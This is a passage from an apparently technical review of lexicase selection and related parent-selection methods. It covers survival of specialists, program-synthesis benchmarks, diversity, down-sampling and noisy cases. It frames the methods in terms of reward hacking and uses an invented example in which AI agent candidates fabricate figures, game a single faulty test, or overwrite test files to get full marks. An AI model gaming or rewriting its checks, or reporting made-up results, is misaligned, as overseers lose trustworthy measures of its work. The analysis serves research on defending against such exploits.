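A specialist in this problem wins only when its own case comes first, which has probability $1/T$. To stay in the population it must win at least one of the $N$ selections in every generation. If the rest of the population stays the same, the probability that it lasts $G$ generations is

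$$\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)^{N}\right)^{G}.$$

$G$ matters because a useful change to a complex program may take many generations to appear, and the specialist has to survive until then. Shahbandegan and Dolson count a specialist as viable if its probability of surviving all $G$ generations is at least one half. For large $N$ and $T$, this means $T$ can be at most about $N/\ln(1.44\,G)$. With 512 selections per generation and 50,000 generations, the limit is about 46 cases. With too many cases for the population size, lexicase selection never finds even one of the best specialists, because every improvement on one case dies out before the next one arrives and the population remains at its starting point of all zeros.

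Shahbandegan and Dolson checked the formula against an earlier experiment by Jose Guadalupe Hernandez and colleagues, which used the same settings and 100 conflicting cases. Lexicase selection kept optimal candidates for about 40 cases on average. This falls between two thresholds calculated from the formula. One specialist has an even chance of surviving alongside 46 types of rival, and a whole set of specialists has an even chance of surviving when it contains about 35. A method that ranks candidates by Pareto comparisons kept them for about 90 cases. The cases in this problem conflict as severely as possible, and Shahbandegan, Hernandez and Dolson (2026) confirm in *The impact of objective interactions on the performance of massive objective optimization algorithms* that the way objectives interact strongly affects results.

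An exploit can be a specialist too, so the same formula estimates how long one would last. Suppose a single candidate games one faulty case out of 100, passes the trick on unchanged to its offspring, and is selected only when that case comes first. With 1,000 selections per generation, its line has a 98% chance of surviving 500 generations. If the faulty case is one of 1,000, the chance of surviving even ten generations is about 1%. With more cases, such an exploit would die out much sooner, but so would an honest specialist that depends on one case.

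### One honest candidate and three exploits

An invented example allows a direct comparison of the scoring rules. An AI agent has to write a report on some data, and four automatic tests each grade the report from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Candidate H does the work honestly and reasonably well. K writes a polished and detailed report but makes up many of the figures. S writes a nearly unreadable report containing a string that a faulty accuracy test accepts as correct figures. U overwrites the test files so that every test returns full marks.

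| Candidate | Clarity | Detail | Format | Accuracy | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| K, compensates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| S, games one test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| U, overwrites all tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

With U left out for now, the mean picks K, because its gains of 0.2 on three tests outweigh its loss of 0.4 on accuracy. The minimum scores each candidate by its worst result and picks H. A rule that rewards only full marks on every test rewards none of the three remaining candidates.

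Strict lexicase selection picks K with probability 3/4 and S with probability 1/4. Each test has a single best candidate, so whichever test comes first decides the selection. H never wins because it is not best on any test. Here, replacing the mean with strict lexicase selection moves a quarter of the wins from one exploit to another.

ε-lexicase selection does better. On clarity, the scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.1 have a median of 0.8, and their distances from it are 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The tolerance is therefore 0.2, and a candidate needs at least 0.8 to survive. Detail and format give the same cutoff. On accuracy, the distances are 0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the tolerance is again 0.2 and the cutoff is again 0.8. H is the only candidate that passes all four tests, and the static form always selects it. The semi-dynamic form does too, since H stays within 0.2 of the best score in every smaller pool.

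The dynamic form recomputes the tolerance for each pool. If clarity comes first, H and K remain. If detail comes next, their scores of 0.8 and 1 shrink the tolerance to 0.1, which removes H. Format would also remove H, while accuracy would remove K. K therefore wins with two of the three possible next tests, and the same is true when detail or format comes first. If accuracy comes first, H and S remain, and H wins on the next test. Overall, H and K each win half the selections.

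When U is added, the tolerances must be recomputed because they depend on the whole population. On clarity, the scores are now 0.1, 0.8, 1 and 1. Their median is 0.9, and the median distance from it is 0.1. The cutoff rises to 0.9, so H no longer passes. The same happens on the other three tests, so H fails all four and only U passes them all.

| Rule | Winner among H, K and S | Winner after U joins |
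|---|---|---|
| Mean | K | U |
| Minimum | H | U |
| Strict lexicase | K 3/4, S 1/4 | U |
| ε-lexicase, static or semi-dynamic | H | U |
| ε-lexicase, dynamic | H 1/2, K 1/2 | U |
| Full marks on every test | none | U |

If the designer had instead fixed the static tolerance at 0.2, H and U would both pass every test and each would win half the time. This is H's best result against U under any of these rules, and it happens because a tolerance of 0.2 ignores the difference between their scores.

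### Exploits that compensate

K's method works whenever a rule lets strong results on some cases make up for a weak one. Strict lexicase selection does not allow this within a single selection, but K still wins three times in four because most selections are decided without using accuracy. Without S, K would win just as often, and H would win the remaining quarter of selections, those in which accuracy came first.

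The result changes if honest work can match K where K is strong. An honest candidate that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0.8 in place of H would match or beat K on every case, so by the theorem of La Cava and colleagues K could no longer win. The honest candidate would be selected three quarters of the time, and S would still be selected a quarter of the time. Lexicase selection suits this situation best, and the situation is common with unit tests, where a correct program passes everything. The brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests would lose its chance as soon as a correct program appeared in the same group. Until then, it could be selected for the tests that it alone passes.

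ε-lexicase selection protected H without requiring it to match K, but that protection depends on the rest of the population. With three candidates, the tolerance on a case equals the distance from the middle score to the nearer of the other two. H survived because its score was always in the middle and closer to the best score than to the worst. If H had scored 0.6 on every test, it would have failed accuracy, and S would have won whenever that test came first.

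Copies of K also remove the tolerance's protection, so the tolerance protects honest candidates least once the exploit has begun to spread. With two copies of K alongside H and S, the cutoff on clarity, detail and format rises to 0.9, and H fails all three. The semi-dynamic form then gives H one quarter of the wins and the two copies of K a combined three quarters.

Scoring by the minimum is a more direct defence, since no gain on the first three tests can raise K's score above 0.4. But it needs the tests to use comparable scales. If the clarity test gave everyone a tenth of the usual score, H's minimum would be 0.08 and K's would be 0.1, so K would win. Strict lexicase selection would be unaffected, because it compares candidates on one test at a time.

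The minimum is also sensitive to tests that are too harsh. Suppose the accuracy test rejects some of H's correct figures and gives H a score of 0.3. H now has a lower minimum than K and loses, although its report is as good as before. A test that nobody can pass is worse, because every candidate then ties at a minimum of 0.

Requiring full marks on every test stops compensation, but in this example it also gives H and S the same reward, so optimization does not favor H. A lower pass mark can help. If every test requires at least 0.75, H earns the reward and K and S do not. But the designer has to know where to set the mark, and at 0.85 none of the three would earn the reward. ε-lexicase selection avoids this choice by setting its cutoffs from the population, so copies of K can move them.

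### Exploits of a single faulty case

S wins a quarter of strict lexicase selections despite three terrible scores. In general, suppose one case in the set $C$ is faulty. If a candidate games that case and no other candidate does as well on it, the candidate wins whenever the case comes first, whatever its other scores are. This happens with probability $1/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of cases. The candidate's total chance of winning is at least that high, and may be higher because it can also win after surviving other cases.

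Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020), in *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*, note that lexicase selection often stops before considering every case, so errors on the remaining cases have no effect. Spector and colleagues say that the specialists it selects can be "atrociously bad" on many cases. The selection rule can't distinguish a specialist with useful code from S, since both have one excellent score and several bad ones.

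With 100 cases and 1,000 selections per generation, an exploit like S becomes a parent at least ten times each generation on average. If three of the 100 cases are copies of the same faulty test, the exploit's minimum expected share of selections rises from 1% to 3%. Adding copies of a good test lowers the share that goes to the faulty one, although the copies add no new information about the candidates.

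Averaging is a good defence against S. Gaming one test can raise a mean over $|C|$ tests by at most $1/|C|$, which is far too little for S to win. Using the minimum also works, because the trick leaves S's worst scores unchanged. Static and semi-dynamic ε-lexicase selection rejected S because H came close enough to it on accuracy. Batches can help for a similar reason. If the tests are split into two pairs, S has a mean of 0.55 on the pair that includes accuracy, H has 0.8 and K has 0.7. H wins when that pair comes first and K wins when the other does, so H and K are each selected with probability one half and S is never selected.

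The trick is harder to stop when a better candidate uses it. If K's report included the string from S, it would score 1 on every test, although its figures would still be false. A crossover of K and S could produce such a report, and strict lexicase selection selects both as parents. The same mechanism could combine separate specialists in addition and subtraction into a calculator, which would also score 1 on every test.

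### Exploits of every case at once

U wins under every rule in the table, and no better way of combining the four scores would change that. The mean, the minimum, strict lexicase selection and the full-marks rule never favour a candidate over one that beats it outright. U has the highest possible score on every test, so none of these rules can rank another candidate above it. A rule that did would also have to reject an honest report with full marks, because its scores would be identical to U's.

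Requiring full marks makes matters worse in one respect, because among H, K, S and U it rewards only U. The optimizer would therefore learn only to overwrite the tests, even though this rule looks like the strictest of the six.

The defence therefore has to change the scores themselves, by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach or by adding a check that its trick does not affect. Suppose the developer adds a fifth test on a separate machine, where U scores 0 because it wrote no report and H scores 0.8 as usual. U's scores are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, making it a more extreme version of K. Between U and H, the mean is tied at 0.8, U wins four times in five under strict lexicase selection, and H wins on the minimum. With two protected tests, H also wins on the mean, by 0.8 to 0.67, but U still wins two times in three under strict lexicase selection.

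## Experiments in program synthesis: success rates and diversity

Strict lexicase selection can select a program as a parent because of one excellent result, whether that result comes from a useful skill or a trick. Keeping such programs helps only if their descendants eventually solve the whole problem. Most of the evidence on this comes from program synthesis, in which a system has to produce a program from examples of inputs and correct outputs.

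### Success rates

In 2014, Helmuth and colleagues compared lexicase selection with tournaments of several sizes and with implicit fitness sharing on four uncompromising problems: finding certain terms in finite algebras, designing circuits that multiply binary numbers, reproducing the word-counting program *wc*, and finding an expression for the factorial function. Implicit fitness sharing still gives each program a single score but makes rarely solved cases worth more. If $n_k$ programs solve case $k$, each of them earns $1/n_k$ for it. Only complete solutions counted as successes, and lexicase selection improved performance on all four problems.

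A year later, Helmuth and Spector published a benchmark suite of 29 problems from introductory programming textbooks, and most later experiments drew on it. One problem, Replace Space with Newline, asks for a program that prints a text with line breaks in place of spaces and returns the number of other characters. The standard set-up evolved 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector report in *Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance* that 51 of 100 runs solved this problem with lexicase selection, against 8 of 100 with tournaments of seven. On Double Letters, which asks for a program that prints every letter twice and every exclamation mark three times, six runs succeeded with lexicase selection and none with tournaments. If the two methods were equally good, all six successes would come from the same method only about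 3% of the time.

A run counts as a success on these benchmarks only if its program passes every training case and every case in a larger, unseen set. A program that only memorized the training answers fails. But the unseen cases use the same scoring procedure, so they would not reveal a program that exploited a flaw in that procedure. The success counts measure how well a method finds programs that pass tests, not how well it resists reward hacking. The researchers did not deliberately include faulty tests or count exploits, and a method that searches better might also find exploits sooner.

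In 2020, Helmuth and colleagues compared the methods again with a newer mutation operator, which inserts random instructions and deletes others. They added a hybrid method to find out which part of lexicase selection matters. For each selection, the hybrid draws a random subset of the cases, on average a tenth of them, and picks the program with the lowest total error on it. Like lexicase selection, it considers the whole population, but it still adds up errors. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100, starting with the problems on which lexicase selection gained most over tournaments.

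| Problem | Lexicase | Random subset, summed | Tournament of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| String Lengths Backwards | 94 | 62 | 27 |
| X-Word Lines | 61 | 1 | 0 |
| Vector Average | 88 | 72 | 32 |
| Negative to Zero | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 87 | 88 | 41 |
| Syllables | 38 | 46 | 2 |
| Last Index of Zero | 62 | 63 | 30 |
| Compare String Lengths | 32 | 45 | 3 |
| Double Letters | 19 | 10 | 0 |
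| Scrabble Score | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Mirror Image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total of 1,100** | **674** | **542** | **265** |

Lexicase selection was significantly better than tournament selection on every problem except Mirror Image, which all three methods solved every time. The hybrid achieved about two thirds of the total gain without comparing programs on single cases. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing which cases count from one selection to the next. The random order of cases helps further on some problems, most clearly on X-Word Lines, where the program must lay out a text with a given number of words on each line.

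Tournament size also matters. When Helmuth and colleagues let the hybrid choose among only seven random programs, they could not distinguish its results from those of ordinary tournaments. A specialist can win when its best cases come up early, but only if it is in the tournament.

*Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) made a much wider comparison of 21 selection methods on 12 problems, with 100 runs of each combination. It ranked the methods by number of successes and averaged the ranks over ten of the problems. Lexicase selection with down-sampling came first with an average rank of 2.2. Standard lexicase selection averaged 6.2, implicit fitness sharing 15.1 and tournament selection 15.2. The top ten methods were all forms of lexicase selection. However, average ranks don't show how much the methods differed in number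 of successes, and only some of the differences were statistically significant.

The ε-lexicase and batch variants averaged 7.3 and 8.8, somewhat worse than the strict rule. Helmuth and Abdelhady advise against either for program synthesis. In the earlier example with one honest report and three exploits, these variants gave the honest report a chance against an exploit of a single test. The features that helped there may make it slightly harder to find a correct program.

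### Do the specialists matter?

*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run on the Replace Space with Newline problem in which the first generation to contain any solutions contained 45, all with the same parent. By total error, the parent and grandparent were in the worst quarter of their generations, and the grandparent was near the very bottom. Under tournament selection with tournaments of seven and no ties, the entire worst quarter of a population receives only about 6 selections in 100,000.

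The pattern holds beyond that one family tree. Across eight problems, lexicase selection chose 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population by total error, while tournament selection chose 3.3%. Without ties, tournaments would have chosen only 0.8%. Even near the end of successful runs, when one might expect good all-round programs to dominate, lexicase selection chose parents with poor total error far more often than tournaments did, according to *Specialization and elitism in lexicase and tournament selection* (2018).

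Each of the eight problems had at least 100 training cases, but most lexicase selections used fewer than 25, and often fewer than ten. Poor results on the remaining cases did not affect those selections. The exception was Mirror Image, where an answer can only be right or wrong and many programs tie.

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector tested whether these parents contribute to success by removing them. Before each round of selection, they ranked the 1,000 programs by total error and allowed only the best to become parents, with cutoffs ranging from the best 10% to the whole population. If specialists are useful, a stricter cutoff should lower lexicase selection's success rate and make little difference to tournaments, which rarely choose the excluded programs.

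The results broadly matched that prediction. Under lexicase selection, stricter cutoffs significantly reduced the number of successful runs on all eight problems. Under tournament selection, the 2019 paper reports no significant trend on any problem, while Helmuth and colleagues report a significant trend on two problems in the expanded 2020 version. Even when only the best 10% could become parents, tournament results differed significantly on just one problem from those when the whole population was eligible.

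The effect was weaker with the newer mutation operator. With that operator, excluding programs with poor total error reduced success on five of the eight problems and made little or no difference on the other three (Last Index of Zero, Mirror Image and Syllables). How much specialists help therefore depends partly on how the system varies its programs, and a better mutation operator may find some solutions without them.

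Some of the damage in this experiment could also come from having fewer programs to choose from, rather than from losing specialists, because the filter at its strictest leaves only 100 possible parents. The hybrid method separately supports the specialist explanation, because it keeps the whole population and improves on tournaments by giving specialists a better chance.

The same cutoff on total error would remove many exploits of a single faulty case. It would probably exclude Report S from the earlier example, which fooled the accuracy test but did terribly on everything else. But on most of these problems, the cutoff also excluded programs needed to evolve a solution. Adding one to lexicase selection would therefore protect against exploits like S, but would probably reduce its ability to solve hard problems.

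### Diversity

Lexicase selection also tends to keep populations more varied. Researchers often measure this by error diversity, the percentage of distinct score vectors, or lists of errors, in a population. If 1,000 programs produce only 150 distinct vectors, error diversity is 15%, however different the code looks.

Comparing whole runs makes it hard to isolate the effect of selection, because each run starts from a different population. In their 2016 experiment on diversity recovery, Helmuth and colleagues avoided this problem by saving 12 populations from earlier runs on Replace Space with Newline and Double Letters. They continued each population for 20 generations, 100 times with lexicase selection and 100 times with tournaments of seven.

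Four of the saved populations had error diversity above 90%, and lexicase selection kept it high. On Replace Space with Newline, tournament selection reduced it to around 50% within five to ten generations.

Diversity in another four populations had fallen to 15% or less under tournament selection. Lexicase selection quickly restored it. On Replace Space with Newline, median diversity passed 50% after eight generations from one population and after four from the other. Under continued tournament selection, diversity barely changed from either starting point, apart from a few unusual runs. On Double Letters, lexicase selection raised the median above 60% in one population and 75% in the other, while tournament selection produced modest increases.

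The last four populations came from lexicase runs that had recently lost at least 25 percentage points of diversity. The difference between lexicase and tournament selection was smallest in these populations. Lexicase selection regained roughly 15 to 20 points over the 20 generations on Replace Space with Newline, but diversity crashed again in some runs on Double Letters. Tournament selection lost further diversity in three of the four populations.

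Part of the explanation is how each method treats copies. Under strict lexicase selection, programs with identical score vectors are kept or eliminated together, so their combined chance of being selected doesn't depend on how many there are. Under tournament selection, each copy can be drawn separately, so more copies give the group more chances to win. If a tenth of the population shares the best total error, that group wins 52% of tournaments of seven. If it grows to half the population, it wins more than 99%.

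This difference also applies to exploits. Under tournament selection, an exploit with the best average score can take over a population in a few generations. Under lexicase selection, an exploit that wins one selection in 100 will not win more often just because it has more copies, as long as its competition from the rest of the population stays the same.

More diversity does not necessarily lead to more solutions. On Vector Average, excluding the programs with the worst total error made lexicase populations more diverse but less successful. Helmuth and colleagues also point to novelty search, which rewards programs for behaving differently from others. In an earlier study, it produced more diverse populations than lexicase selection but solved significantly fewer problems. It also ranked close to random selection in Helmuth and Abdelhady's comparison. Diversity seems to help when it is among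 programs that are each very good at something, and novelty search does not specifically select for such programs.

### Hyperselection

Instead of spreading its choices around, lexicase selection sometimes gives one program a large share of all the parent selections in a generation, which is called a hyperselection event. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016), in *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection*, reported single programs receiving more than 90% of selections. Tournament selection cannot do this in a sizable population, because a program can win only the tournaments it enters. With 1,000 programs and tournaments of seven, each program enters about 0.7% of them.

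To measure how often a single program receives a large share of the selections, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector ran lexicase selection and tournament selection 100 times each on every one of nine problems. With lexicase selection, on seven of the problems, a single program received 5% or more of the selections at least about once every ten generations, and 10% or more at least about once every 25 generations. With tournament selection, no program ever received as much as 5%.

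Such a program might be a breakthrough that deserves many offspring, so hyperselection could explain some of lexicase selection's success. The researchers tested this with a method that draws programs from a pool chosen by lexicase selection but uses them about as often as tournaments would. It performed about as well as ordinary lexicase selection. They conclude that lexicase selection works well because of which programs it selects, not because it selects some of them extremely often.

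Their test does not rule out that several programs with the same score vector might together dominate a generation, even if none of them does so alone. Helmuth and colleagues call this semantic hyperselection and leave it for later research.

Although hyperselection makes little difference to success rates, it could affect how quickly an exploit spreads. A program that beats every other program outright receives every lexicase selection in its first generation. With tournaments of seven in a population of 1,000, such a program would at first receive about 0.7% of selections. If its offspring were exact copies, their share would rise to 5%, 29% and 91% over the next three generations. Tournament selection would not stop an exploit that works on every test, but it would allow a few more generations to notice it.

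### How much comes from down-sampling?

The best method in Helmuth and Abdelhady's ranking combined lexicase selection with down-sampling. Tournament selection can also use down-sampling, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of lexicase selection from that of down-sampling.

Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, did so on six problems, with 1,000 programs in each population and 50 runs of each combination. Every run was limited to 60 million program executions, enough for 300 generations on all 200 training cases or nearly 6,000 on samples of ten. They tested random samples and informed samples, which favour cases solved by different sets of programs. Success again required passing all the training cases and an unseen test set.

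The experiments compared lexicase selection with tournament selection using tournaments of 30, implicit fitness sharing with tournaments of the same size, and fitness-proportionate selection, which gives each program a chance of selection proportional to its aggregated score. The table shows total successes across all six problems, out of 300 runs.

| Selection method | All cases | Random samples | Informed samples |
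|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportionate | 0 | 25 | 19 |
| Tournament of 30 | 16 | 118 | 129 |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 16 | 83 | 149 |
| Lexicase | 71 | 154 | 201 |

Tournament selection on random samples of the cases (down-sampling) had 118 successes, compared with 71 for lexicase selection on all cases. Switching from tournament selection on all cases to lexicase selection on random samples added 138 successes. Down-sampling added 102 of these when introduced before lexicase selection and 83 when introduced after it, so on average it accounted for about two thirds of the gain and lexicase selection for the other third.

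The results behind these totals varied widely by problem. With random samples, lexicase selection solved Fizz Buzz in 32 of 50 runs, and tournaments solved it in only 4. On Count Odds, which asks how many numbers in a list are odd, tournaments succeeded in 31 runs and lexicase selection in 10. With informed samples, lexicase selection solved Count Odds in 49 runs and tournaments in 34. Boldi and colleagues chose five of the six problems because earlier work had shown how informed down-sampling affects them, so the totals do not represent program synthesis in general.

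Even with down-sampling, tournament selection does poorly when the tournaments are small. With random samples, tournaments of ten had 86 successes in total, tournaments of five had 25 and tournaments of two had 3. The earlier experiments used tournaments of seven, which may explain some of lexicase selection's lead in them.

Boldi and colleagues suspect that down-sampling helps mainly because the evaluations it saves allow more generations. It also changes which cases count, so specialists get a good total score whenever the sample suits them, much as in the hybrid method. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) found that down-sampling often helped in symbolic regression even without extra generations, and that tournament selection with down-sampling performed about as well as ε-lexicase selection while running faster. Averaging over a changing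 set of cases therefore seems to provide part of the benefit of case-by-case selection.

### Population size and duplicate cases

With a fixed evaluation budget, a larger population also means fewer generations. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) studied this tradeoff in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, using artificial problems in which each candidate is a list of 100 numbers. They tested populations from 50 to 5,000, ran each setting 50 times and allowed 1.5 billion case evaluations per run. With 100 cases, a population of 50 can run for about 300,000 generations, but a population of 5,000 can run for only 3,000.

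In the simplest problem, each number is the score on one case, and the goal is to raise all of them close to 100. Populations of 50, 100 and 500 reached that goal within the budget, while those of 1,000 and 5,000 were still improving when it ran out.

The order reversed when the cases conflicted, with larger populations doing better. In that version, only a candidate's largest number counts and its other scores are 0, so each candidate can specialize in just one case. In all 50 runs, a population of 5,000 kept specialists for all 100 cases and brought each one close to the maximum. Smaller populations lost the specialists for some cases. A large population therefore helps if the solution depends on keeping many different skills, but it wastes computation if one line of candidates can keep improving.

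Hernandez and colleagues then added 100, 200 or 400 randomly chosen duplicates of the cases. With 100 duplicates, a case without a copy comes first in one selection in 200 instead of one in 100. In a population of 500, the chance that it never comes first in a given generation rises from 0.7% to 8%, so its specialist may die out.

As the number of duplicates grew, fewer specialists came close to the maximum. With 400 duplicates, the population of 5,000 still contained nearly every kind of specialist, but evaluating 500 cases left only 600 generations to improve them. Populations of 1,000 and 500 produced more specialists close to the maximum. These duplicates were exact copies, but tests that nearly always agree, which are common in real training sets, should shift selection in the same direction.

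## Experiments on unseen, noisy and conflicting cases

Tests on unseen cases are the closest measure of resistance to gaming in this literature. They can detect programs that have memorized the training answers, but not those that exploit the scoring procedure itself. Memorization is the extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting details of the training cases that do not hold elsewhere.

### Unseen cases in program synthesis

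According to the survey by Geiger and colleagues, lexicase selection sometimes produces programs that pass the training cases but fail unseen ones, especially on problems with few possible outputs, such as true or false. On one such problem, it also produced longer programs than tournament selection did, with more branches and loops. Passing a single true-or-false case is weak evidence that a program works, because a guess is right half the time. Extra branches can then correct the remaining errors one case at a time. One remedy is to continue evolution after the first program passes every training case, collect more passing programs and choose the smallest.

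Another remedy is to filter programs on small batches of cases. Sobania and Rothlauf (2022), in *Program Synthesis with Genetic Programming*, tested this on three problems on which lexicase selection was known to overfit. In Compare String Lengths, a program must check whether three strings are in order of increasing length. In Grade, it must convert a score to a letter using four thresholds, and in Small or Large, it must label numbers below 1,000 "small" and numbers of 2,000 or more "large". For each batch size, the researchers did 200 runs, each evolving 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations.

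On Compare String Lengths, 15.5% of runs with batches of two (31 runs) found a program that passed all 1,000 unseen cases, compared with 10% (20 runs) under ordinary lexicase selection. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the batches made no difference. The evidence is more consistent for the generalization rate, the share of programs passing all the training cases that also passed the unseen ones. This rate was highest with batches of two or more on all three problems, and batches of ten or more raised it notably on Grade and on Small or Large.

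Larger batches also slowed the search. On Compare String Lengths, the first program to pass every training case appeared after about 60 generations on average when selection used single cases, and after about 110 when batches contained more than 50 cases. With batches of 25 or more, few runs on any of the three problems produced a program that passed the unseen cases.

Sobania and Rothlauf argue that a high generalization rate can matter more than a high success rate. Suppose one method produces a passing program in half its runs, and nine in ten of those programs are correct. Another produces a passing program in every run, but only half of its programs are correct. The second method finds slightly more correct programs per run, but its user can't tell which are correct without further tests. If the first method doesn't produce a passing program, its user can run it again. The difference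 matters even more in reinforcement learning, where each false success also makes the behaviour behind it more likely.

However, batch variants ranked somewhat below the strict rule in Helmuth and Abdelhady's broader comparison, so batches are not a general improvement. They seem most useful when programs often pass the training cases for the wrong reasons, as happened on the three problems Sobania and Rothlauf chose.

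### Averages over changing cases

Symbolic regression is a harder test of whether selection needs to be case-wise at all. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2024) compared methods on 26 synthetic and real problems, with 500 formulas in each population and 30 runs per setting. Runs that used every case lasted 100 generations, and runs that used random samples of a tenth of the cases lasted 1,000. Runs on informed samples lasted 991, because measuring the distances between cases took as much computation as nine generations.

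The best method depended on the limit set on evaluations or computing time. For a fixed number of evaluations, ε-lexicase selection with either kind of down-sampling did best. With 24 hours of computing time, ε-lexicase selection on random samples and tournament selection on informed samples did best. With an hour or less, the best methods were ε-lexicase selection on batches and batch-tournament selection, which holds ordinary tournaments but decides each one by the average error on a different batch. Tournament selection on informed samples did well in every setting, even though it compares formulas by their average error.

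These runs gave down-sampling extra generations, which could explain its success. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger and colleagues removed that advantage by giving every run 500 candidates and 2,000 generations, so runs on a tenth of the cases used only about a tenth of the evaluations. They repeated each setting 30 times and set aside 30% of the data for testing. They measured overfitting as the difference between a formula's test error and its training error.

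Three of the problems were artificial formulas known as the Friedman problems, to which Geiger and colleagues added various levels of noise. They left the test cases free of noise, so a formula that had fitted the noise would do worse on them. When selection used all the training cases, tournaments gave significantly higher test errors than ε-lexicase selection on two of the three problems. With either kind of down-sampling, the two methods did equally well on those problems at every noise level. In most settings, down-sampling also narrowed the gap between test and training error, most clearly for tournaments.

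Down-sampling helped more when there were more input variables. Geiger and colleagues added up to 45 irrelevant variables to a Friedman formula that depends on only five. With no irrelevant variables, both methods did better on all the cases than on samples. With 20 or 45, down-sampled tournaments had the lowest median test error. The pattern was similar on real data. On two small data sets, ε-lexicase selection was slightly better and down-sampling made no notable difference. On the largest data set, which had 124 variables, tournaments on informed samples did best.

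Down-sampling also gave tournament selection other advantages usually associated with lexicase selection. Tournaments on all the cases produced formulas up to four times as large as those from ε-lexicase selection, and down-sampling removed most of that difference. It also made tournament populations much more diverse and ε-lexicase populations somewhat less diverse. Down-sampled tournaments took about 40% less time than ε-lexicase selection on the same kind of sample.

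These results strengthen the evidence that, at least in symbolic regression, much of the benefit credited to avoiding averages comes from changing which cases affect selection. For a Friedman problem with 70 training cases, each sample contained seven. A formula that fits the noise in one point therefore benefits in only about one generation in ten, while a formula that captures the underlying pattern has an advantage in any sample. Selecting by the average of the seven errors can therefore still favour the second formula.

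By the same reasoning, down-sampling should help an exploit in some generations and hurt it in others. Suppose one of 100 tests is faulty, and each generation uses a random ten. A candidate like Report S, which games the faulty test and fails all the others, would win a tenth of strict lexicase selections when that test is in the sample. When the test is missing, the candidate would win none, and its line would probably die out at once. Without down-sampling, it would win one selection in 100 in every generation, which is the same share on average but gives its line a much better chance of surviving.

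An exploit is harder to remove if it doesn't lower a candidate's scores on the other tests. A candidate that does well on those tests and also exploits the faulty one stays competitive in generations without the faulty test and gains an advantage when that test returns. When scores are averaged, the advantage is up to a tenth of the total score on a sample of ten tests, compared with a hundredth on the full set. Down-sampling should therefore work best against exploits that make a candidate worse at the real task. These predictions would also apply to randomly dropping rubric criteria during language model training.

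In program synthesis, down-sampling seems to help for a different reason. Geiger and colleagues report in their survey that studies of lexicase selection on random samples attribute its higher success rates to evaluating more programs rather than to better generalization. Boldi, Bao and colleagues found that case-wise selection also keeps an advantage over tournament selection in program synthesis when tournaments use down-sampling too. This may be because a program must solve every case exactly, so keeping partial solutions matters more than it does when fitting a curve.

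The choice of average also matters. In *A comparison of tournament and lexicase selection paradigms in regression problems*, Bakurov, Murphy and colleagues (2025) scored formulas by the correlation between their outputs and the correct values instead of by their errors. With this score, tournament selection significantly outperformed a version of lexicase selection with a tolerance. Correlation ignores a constant offset or a change of scale. If the correct values are 1, 2 and 3 and a formula returns 11, 12 and 13, its squared error is 100 on every case, but its correlation is perfect and subtracting 10 would correct its outputs.

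A strict case-by-case comparison cannot use correlation, which is undefined for a single case. Bakurov and colleagues found that the batch version of their lexicase method, which considers several cases together, also benefited from correlation. Keeping the cases apart prevents good results on some cases from making up for bad results on others, but it can also hide a relationship between a candidate's errors that would show how close it is to a solution.

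### Noise and faulty cases

Lexicase selection might be especially sensitive to errors in individual cases, because a single case can eliminate a candidate. Aenugu and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems*, tested this in systems that evolve if-then rules and let the rules vote on how to classify an example. To produce new rules, the system takes one example, finds the rules that classify it correctly and chooses two of them as parents.

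Lexicase selection makes that choice by filtering the rules on further examples. It eliminates a rule that gets an example wrong or whose condition does not match the example. Aenugu and Spector's batch version instead calculates each rule's accuracy on the examples it applies to in a batch of 100, and keeps the rule if its accuracy exceeds 0.9. The batch version therefore averages over examples and also stops penalizing rules for examples outside their scope, and either change could affect the results.

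The clearest success came with sparse data. In the 20-bit multiplexer problem, the first four bits identify one of the other 16, and the correct answer is the value of that bit. The system trained on only 2,000 of about a million possible inputs. Both lexicase methods were almost perfectly accurate on the training examples. On unseen examples, the batch version was also almost perfect and outperformed every other method over 50 runs, with fewer rules.

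The results were less favourable on a noisy problem, which asks what digit a seven-segment display shows when each segment has a 10% chance of being wrong, so more than half of the examples contain at least one error. Strict lexicase selection did worst. Fitness-proportionate selection, which uses an aggregated score, did best, and the batch version did reasonably well. When Aenugu and Spector withheld part of the data, the batch version came second.

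Aenugu and Spector explain this failure by the fact that most rules correctly classified fewer than five examples, so a few randomly chosen examples could eliminate nearly all of them. Noise may therefore not be the main cause. The same difficulty could arise with a rubric if the scoring procedure counted criteria that don't apply to a response as failures.

Informed down-sampling can make faulty data points more influential because it favours points with unusual results. Geiger, Briesch and Sobania (2026) found in *ROIDS* that one faulty point entered the sample in almost every generation, whereas random sampling would have included it only a tenth of the time.

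ROIDS, the correction mentioned earlier, first excludes the cases with the highest mean error (the worst 5% in these experiments). To test it, Geiger and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training points with noise four times as variable as the original values. All runs used tournament selection, so the experiment tests the choice of cases, not lexicase selection. The table shows the median error on clean test data over 100 runs. Errors are comparable only within a row.

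| Training data | Random samples | Informed samples | ROIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1, clean | 4.63 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
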